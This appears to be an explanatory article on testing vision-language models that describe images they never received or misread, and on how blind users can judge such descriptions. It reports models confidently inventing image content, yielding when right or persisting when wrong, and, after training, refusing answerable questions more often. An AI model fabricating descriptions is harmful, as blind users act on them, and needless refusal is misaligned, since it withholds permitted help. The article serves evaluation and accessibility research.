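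The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. After cleaning, they were one or two percentage points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three.

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is lower than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The cleaned set contains only questions the model got wrong without the image, so it would be wrong again if it gave the same answers with the image. That would suggest that the model favors patterns in the text over the image. But the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and wrong reference answers would also lower the score.

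### Swapping the image

Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 1,000 questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of the image the model received. It accepted a response to a wrong image if the model pointed out the problem or described what the image showed.

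Before further training, ten models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images. The researchers then trained the models to answer when the image was right and decline when it was black or wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Outcome | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
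| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained model still failed on about a quarter of the wrong images of the same kind, and it also refused more often when nothing was wrong. The rate of these unnecessary refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across training runs, so two models trained the same way may behave differently.

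Testing with black images alone is not enough. When the researchers trained the model with only right and black images, it produced mirages on none of the black images but on 91.6% of wrong images of either kind. An app could therefore detect every failed upload and still answer a question about a user's kitchen from someone else's photograph.

A model given an open request such as "Describe this image" should describe whichever photograph it gets, so a tester can compare each description of a kitchen with its own photograph and with photographs of other kitchens. If nine of eleven claims are true of the right kitchen and seven are true of a typical other one, most of the apparent accuracy could come from general knowledge of kitchens. The claims that are true only of the right kitchen are better evidence that the model used the image.

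### Changing and degrading details

Changing one detail of an image tests a single claim more directly than swapping the whole image, which changes many things at once. Suppose a tester photographs 50 kitchen counters twice, once with canned pears and once with canned peaches. Testers should count a pair of photographs as correct only if the model answers correctly for both. A model that always answers "pears" is right on half the photographs but gets no pairs correct, and one that chooses between the two fruits at random gets a quarter of the pairs correct on average.

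In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed details in classic visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equally long lines look unequal. A model that has learned about the illusion from text can answer "equal" without comparing the lines, but that answer is wrong if the image is edited so that one line is clearly longer. Sun and colleagues report that models often repeat the familiar answer after such a change, even when the difference is obvious to people.

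Their test, VI-Probe, makes the change in steps and includes matching images without the element that causes the illusion. If a model compares two plain lines correctly but repeats the familiar answer when the lines have arrowheads, memory is the likely cause. If it also fails on the plain lines, it may be unable to see the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's repeated answers to memory overriding the image, Claude Opus 4.1's to competition between memory and perception, and Qwen models' to limits in visual processing.

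The effect may be weaker in ordinary photographs, because people have written far more about famous illusions than about any particular kitchen counter. Familiar packaging could still cause a similar mistake, for example if a brand known for its peaches starts selling pears in a nearly identical can.

Changing a detail can also show that a model uses the wrong part of the image. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* describes a 2018 study of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays. A neural network identified the hospital an X-ray came from 99.95% of the time. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another, so knowing the hospital was enough to predict it with an AUROC of 0.861. A model that relied on marks identifying the hospital would pass the removal and swap tests, because its answers depend on the image. Exposing it would require changing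 the marks while leaving the lungs as they are.

Degrading the image is the least conclusive of the four tests. A kettle is still recognisable in a blurred photograph, so a model that keeps mentioning it may be using the image well. The test works best on details that people can no longer make out, such as the print on the can. The words of the description are a better guide than stated confidence, which often hardly changes when the image gets worse. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right images, the rate at which one of their trained models declined rose from 29.2% to 63.0%.

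### Newer models and automatic checks

No Phantom-0 results appear to have been published for models released since mid-2026. The newest models in a comparable test are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, which *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested with the same four kinds of image. The paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image. The table shows its figures multiplied by 4/3, which gives mirages as a share of the black and wrong images only.

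| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to classify the image first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The rates in the first column are probably too high, because the judge read only the responses, so it counted correct remarks about a wrong image as mirages. The second column shows how often a model classified a black or wrong image as related to the question. Part of the drop between the columns therefore comes from the change of measure, but asking about the image first also seems to help these models. It helped some weaker models very little.

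Anthropic runs a more general test with prompts that refer to missing material. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a score of 93.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, where higher is better, and 80.8% for the best earlier model. It doesn't limit the test to images, so the scores don't measure how often models handle failed photo uploads correctly.

Miah and colleagues also built a detector that runs before the model answers. It uses CLIP to measure how well parts of the image match the question at successive stages of processing. On its own, it let through 10% of the black and wrong images, and it added about 0.17 seconds to a request that took 2.7 seconds. Simple pixel statistics easily caught black images. For chest X-rays, the detector's AUROC for distinguishing the right image from another patient's was 0.497, no better than guessing.

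Another automatic check compares each answer with what the model writes without the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart images, which combined this comparison with other checks, produced no mirages. Like the log ratio with and without the image, the comparison may penalize correct descriptions of typical scenes.

### Testing a system before use

A hospital or app developer can combine these tests into a short protocol:

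1. **Use the finished system.** Run every test through the app with its normal instructions, since a single added line can change how often a model invents an image.
2. **Make uploads fail.** Send no file, a damaged file, a black image and the previous photograph in place of the new one. Ordinary software should catch all four before the model answers. It can check that a file arrived, opens as an image and isn't blank, and compare a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) to confirm that the model received the file the user sent.
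3. **Remove and swap the image.** Bypass the upload check and ask at least 100 typical questions, each once without an image and once with a wrong image of the same kind. If the model invents no answers in 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence.
4. **Change the details that matter most.** For a kitchen, photograph pairs with pears and peaches or with a burner on and off, and report the share of pairs with two correct answers.
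5. **Degrade those details.** Blur or darken the photographs until sighted people can't make out the label, then count how often the model still names the fruit.
6. **Include clear, correct photographs.** Report how often the system declines to describe them, because a system that always declines would pass steps 2, 3 and 5.
7. **Repeat the tests after every change** to the model, its instructions or the upload software.

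## Presenting uncertain descriptions to people who cannot see the image

A calibrated score helps someone who cannot see the image only if it affects how much they rely on each claim. Readers can over-trust a description by relying on its false claims or under-trust it by dismissing its true ones. A warning that makes them doubt everything reduces over-trust but increases under-trust, so a test of any presentation has to measure both.

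### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two universities studied over-trust in image captions. They first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information and four were completely wrong. Captioning has since improved so much that these error rates don't apply to current models, but the study is still useful evidence about readers.

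The researchers told the participants that a program had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that openings such as "I'm 98% sure that's" showed how confident the program was. The participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway, and when a caption didn't fit its tweet, they tended to invent a connection. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which opened with a warning of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the skateboarder must be an old man. She had said she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she would probably have shared this one.

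The participants also underestimated how wrong a caption could be. One participant was ready to accept that a "tennis racquet" in a caption might really be a badminton racquet or a beach ball, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David.

### Wording that stresses the chance of error

MacLeod and colleagues then randomly assigned 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users to one of four wordings in an online experiment.

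| | Stresses that the caption is right | Stresses that it may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" |
| Words | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

Everyone read the same ten tweets. Four captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly, and two were in between. The wording made no significant difference to how much people trusted the captions overall. For the four that fitted badly, average trust was 1.8 on a three-point scale with the wording that stressed error and 2.0 with the other. People also rated these captions less helpful for understanding the picture when the wording stressed error, at 3.4 out of 5 instead of 3.8. They rated the captions that fitted well more helpful with that wording, at 4.0 instead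 of 3.8. Numbers and words gave similar results.

The researchers recommend the wording that stresses error. This is sensible, but the effects are small and less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because those tests treat the data as 400 independent ratings when they come from 100 people who each rated four captions. The two verbal versions also expressed different amounts of doubt about the same caption. When the software's confidence was 25% or less, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is".

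A caption can also fit its context and still be wrong. Of the four captions that fitted well, one named a bear instead of two otters, and another named broccoli instead of pasta with pesto. Readers who judge captions by fit will miss such errors. They can't tell canned peaches from canned pears this way, for example, because both are equally plausible in a kitchen.

The stated confidence hardly affected trust, which averaged 2.0 for captions with high confidence and 1.96 for those with low confidence. People were partly justified in ignoring the numbers, since the software was 98% confident that an alligator on a golf course was a horse. They might pay more attention to a number that had proved reliable over months of use, but an experiment with ten tweets can't test that.

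### Checking without sight

A reader who doubts a claim needs some way to check it. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they do this (*Misfitting With AI*, 2024). All used Seeing AI, and seven had early access to Be My AI. Many had learned what to expect from an app by trying it where they already knew the answer. For example, one participant tested Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell.

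The quickest check is to use another sense. One participant could tell canned beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking the cans. Another knew from the material that a shirt was the lavender one, although the app called it light blue. This works only for objects that the person knows well and that feel or sound different, so shaking probably wouldn't distinguish canned pears from canned peaches.

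Taking a new photograph can help if the first was blurred or badly framed, but a blind user may not know whether the photograph or the model caused the error. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are visible, but participants complained that they had to work out which way to move the phone and how far. Round medicine bottles are harder still because the user has to turn them while the app reads.

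Checking with a second tool takes more time and doesn't always settle the question. Two apps described the same room differently, one mentioning a clock and the other a hat, and a participant still didn't know what was there. A second source is better if it doesn't depend on a picture. One participant, who worked at a school, had Be My AI read the extension number from an office phone, then called the number and reached the school counsellor.

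Many participants ask sighted people they trust when a question is important. For minor questions, such as the colour of a shirt, some wait until somebody is around to confirm the answer, like a driver giving them a lift. This help depends on other people's time and patience, and the daughter of the woman in the caption study had already grown tired of being asked about pictures.

Be My AI apologised when one participant told it that an extension number was wrong, but it kept calling an object in a photograph a "hiking pole" when another asked whether it was a white cane. Neither reply is good evidence of what the image shows, because a model may give in when it was right or persist when it was wrong. Participants also wanted to report errors to the developers, though one said that this is work and should be paid.

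Users who cannot see the image disagreed about whether apps should show confidence ratings. One said that a score of 80% for a scanned document would help them decide whether to ask someone to read it aloud. Another wanted the app to mark the doubtful passage. A third doubted that an app could calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare with. A developer can answer this objection by testing the app on labelled documents of the same kind. This gives an error rate for such documents but can't show whether the app read a particular document correctly.

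These interviews record what people say they do. In the 2017 study, people checked less than they claimed, so the same may be true here.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison between tools. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe the image three times, in response to the same prompt.
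2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single claims and groups those about the same detail. "A red shirt", "a crimson top" and "an orange shirt" end up together if they refer to the same garment.
3. It writes one combined description, in which "or" separates conflicting versions, and keeps a record of which model made each claim.
4. It condenses this into a summary with three parts: agreements, disagreements and claims that only one model made.

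For the kitchen, the summary might list the red kettle, the mugs and the open can as agreements, and pears (GPT-4o and Gemini) versus peaches (Claude) as a disagreement. It might end with the lit burner, marked as appearing only in GPT-4o's description. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also make mistakes at this stage, such as treating two different cans as one.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 15 blind and low-vision people aged 22 to 57 who regularly used AI descriptions. The nine images were chosen to be difficult and included unclear photographs, charts and maps that models often misread, and pictures that raised questions of taste. Each participant received a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description with the summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed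 false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The table gives totals for all participants, and its breakdown omits four irrelevant comments.

| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parts named as unreliable | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False claims correctly named | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly named | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly named | 5 | 17 | 13 |
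| Opinions named | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The main result is that the number of claims participants objected to, rightly or wrongly, rose from 24 to 118, a factor of 4.9. The number of false claims they correctly identified rose even more, from 7 to 63. But nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants also had more to find. When a combined description says that a table top is "marble or glass", at least one version is usually wrong, so a reader who objects to every "or" will often be right. Inconsistency was the reason for 112 of the 118 objections. Participants did learn which details to check, which is what the woman with the can needs to know, but the result doesn't mean that they became five times better at finding the errors in a given description.

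Participants who had only one description relied on weaker clues. They objected to a lack of detail in 13 of 24 cases and to tentative language in five. One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description. Eleven liked the summary best, mainly because it was short. Thirteen found the list of nine descriptions too much to take in, since a screen reader reads them one after another and the listener has to remember the differences. Participants agreed less on how to show the support for each version. Five preferred model names, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indication at all, and two preferred phrases such as "well-supported", which others found ambiguous.

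The summary can itself lead people to trust descriptions too much. One participant felt secure about everything listed under agreements, but models often make the same errors, so a misread label could appear there too.

### Whether readers doubted true claims

Seeing variations led participants to wrongly object to more claims: 5 with a single description, 17 with the list and 13 with the combined version. But excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, the share of objections that were mistaken fell from 5 of 23 (22%) with a single description to 13 of 104 (13%) with the combined version.

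Some of these mistakes involved claims that only some models made. One participant objected to a correct statement about Romania on a map because other models hadn't mentioned the country. The map contained so many numbers that each model had picked different ones. The woman in the kitchen could likewise dismiss the lit burner because other models hadn't mentioned it.

The published counts don't show what share of true claims readers doubted, because they leave out how many true claims each version contained. The share was probably small. If each combined description contained only ten true claims, the 45 readings (15 people with three images each) would cover 450, and the 13 mistaken objections would be about 3% of those. This is only a rough guide to under-trust, because a participant who didn't mention a claim within four minutes may still have been unwilling to rely on it.

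The fall in reliability ratings from 5.78 to 3.93 is harder to interpret. Lower trust was probably right for these images, since Chen and colleagues chose them to be difficult. Nine descriptions of a clear photograph of a kettle might differ only in wording and in which details they mention, and a similar fall in trust would then be a mistake.

A more conclusive test would use the same claims in every version, with known truth labels, and ask participants whether they would act on each claim or check it first. This gives two rates:

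over-trust = false claims relied on ÷ all false claims

under-trust = true claims doubted ÷ all true claims

A reader who doubts every description has an over-trust of 0 and an under-trust of 1. A good presentation lowers over-trust without raising under-trust much.

### Questions that the image can't answer

A model can also present uncertainty by declining to answer. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, using 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. They wrote 882 questions, a third of which couldn't be answered from the videos. For example, a question might ask what a parcel says when the video doesn't show its text. Seven openly available models handled between 7.7% and 17.7% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 56% to 78% of questions about visible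 details such as colour. LLaVA-Video did best on visible details and worst on the unanswerable questions.

The scores may be somewhat too low. The instructions for writing unanswerable questions included examples such as asking whether a certain object is in the image. "No" would be a sensible reply if the object is absent, but the reference answer was always that there wasn't enough information.

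When the researchers told the models to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate, all of them did better on the unanswerable questions, but most still got no more than half right. Two improved a lot but also started declining questions they could have answered, so the user would lose correct answers as well as invented ones.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on this work and quotes one of its authors, Anders Søgaard, as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The paper supports the narrower conclusion that the models usually answered when they should have declined, since it didn't measure how confident the answers were. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

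### A number, a hedge, a disagreement or silence

Suppose the app has a calibrated probability of 0.6 that the can holds pears and 0.3 that it holds peaches. It can present this in four ways.

| Form | What the woman hears | What she can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | "There is a 60% chance that the can holds pears." | That the main alternative is peaches |
| Hedge word | "The can probably holds pears." | How likely "probably" is, and what the alternative is |
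| Marked disagreement | "Six descriptions mention pears and three mention peaches." | How often such a majority is right |
| Silence | "There is an open can." | That the app had a guess about the contents |

A confidence score can help people who cannot see an image weigh the risk of relying on its description, but the score has to have been tested. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), four models stated their confidence on an identification task. As visibility got worse, the confidence of the three small models stayed nearly constant, while that of the largest fell to 0.61. Reading out the small models' numbers unchanged would often give users the same reassurance about an illegible label as about a clear one. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which proposes quality scores for models' explanations, warns that users may rely too much on those scores and calls for extensive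 tests with blind people.

Users can easily mistake percentages of agreement for probabilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, "marble (56%)" means that five of nine descriptions mention marble. If labelled examples show that claims with this much agreement are right 80% of the time, the app should report 80%. Eleven percentages would also make the short kitchen description tedious to listen to, so an app could give numbers only for doubtful claims or when the user asks.

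Hedge words are short but vague. In the 2017 experiment, "I'm pretty sure" covered every confidence from 26% to 60%, so it could introduce a caption that was probably wrong. A developer should give each phrase a narrow range and choose the phrase from the calibrated score. If the model generates its own hedges, a confident sentence may reflect only its style. Hedging every claim prevents users from telling which claims are more doubtful than others.

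A description that marks disagreement between models, such as "pears or peaches", has the advantage of mentioning the peaches. If someone in the household has a peach allergy, the user can act on this description without knowing the exact probabilities. The app can also get the alternative from a single model by using its second most likely answer.

If the app says nothing about the fruit, she can't act on a false claim about it, but she also can't tell that something was left out. The app can avoid this by saying, "There is an open can, but I can't tell reliably what is in it." She then knows what to check, and the app hasn't risked a false claim about the contents.

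The studies above didn't compare these four forms directly. A combination seems most promising for the can: "The can holds pears or peaches, more likely pears." It is short, mentions the danger and shows which fruit is more likely.

### Medicine labels and scenery

How much certainty a reader needs depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that a claim is true, L the loss from acting on it when it is false, and c the cost of a reliable check, checking is worthwhile when

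(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose scanning the can's barcode counts as a loss of 1. If the woman is making dessert for herself and likes both fruits, opening the wrong can might count as a loss of 2. With p = 0.6, the expected loss from not scanning is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she needn't scan. If a guest has a peach allergy and the loss from opening the wrong can is 5,000, the expected loss is 2,000, and she should scan unless p is above 0.9998.

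Mistakes in describing scenery usually do almost no harm. If a model describes a beech in a holiday photograph as an oak, the listener would gain little from checking the description or from being told how uncertain the model is about every tree. A plain description is best, with more detail about the uncertainty for anyone who asks, such as someone who wants to publish the picture with a caption.

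Reading a medicine label is more like the case of the guest with the allergy. Chen and colleagues mention models that mistake "6mg" for "8mg", an error that a listener can't detect from the description. With the same values as above, a reading that is 97% certain still has an expected loss of 150, but many people would take "97% certain" as permission to go ahead. To show with 95% confidence that such readings are wrong at most 0.02% of the time, a developer would need about 15,000 independent labelled examples with no errors. Until someone has that evidence, the app should tell users to confirm the name and dose with a barcode reader or a pharmacist, even when all the models agree.

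An app can apply such a rule to medicines automatically, but it has no information about the guest's allergy unless someone provides it. If the user entered the allergy in the settings, the app would always name peaches as a possibility, however likely pears seemed. Otherwise, it should give her the alternatives and let her decide.

An app that describes images to blind people should mention even an unlikely hazard if the possible harm is serious enough. Suppose a stove burner may be on. A false alarm makes the user spend a few seconds feeling for heat, but she may burn herself if the app fails to warn her when the burner is on. A warning is worthwhile when the probability of the hazard times the harm the warning would prevent exceeds the harm of a false alarm. If a burn would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the app should warn her at any probability above 1%.
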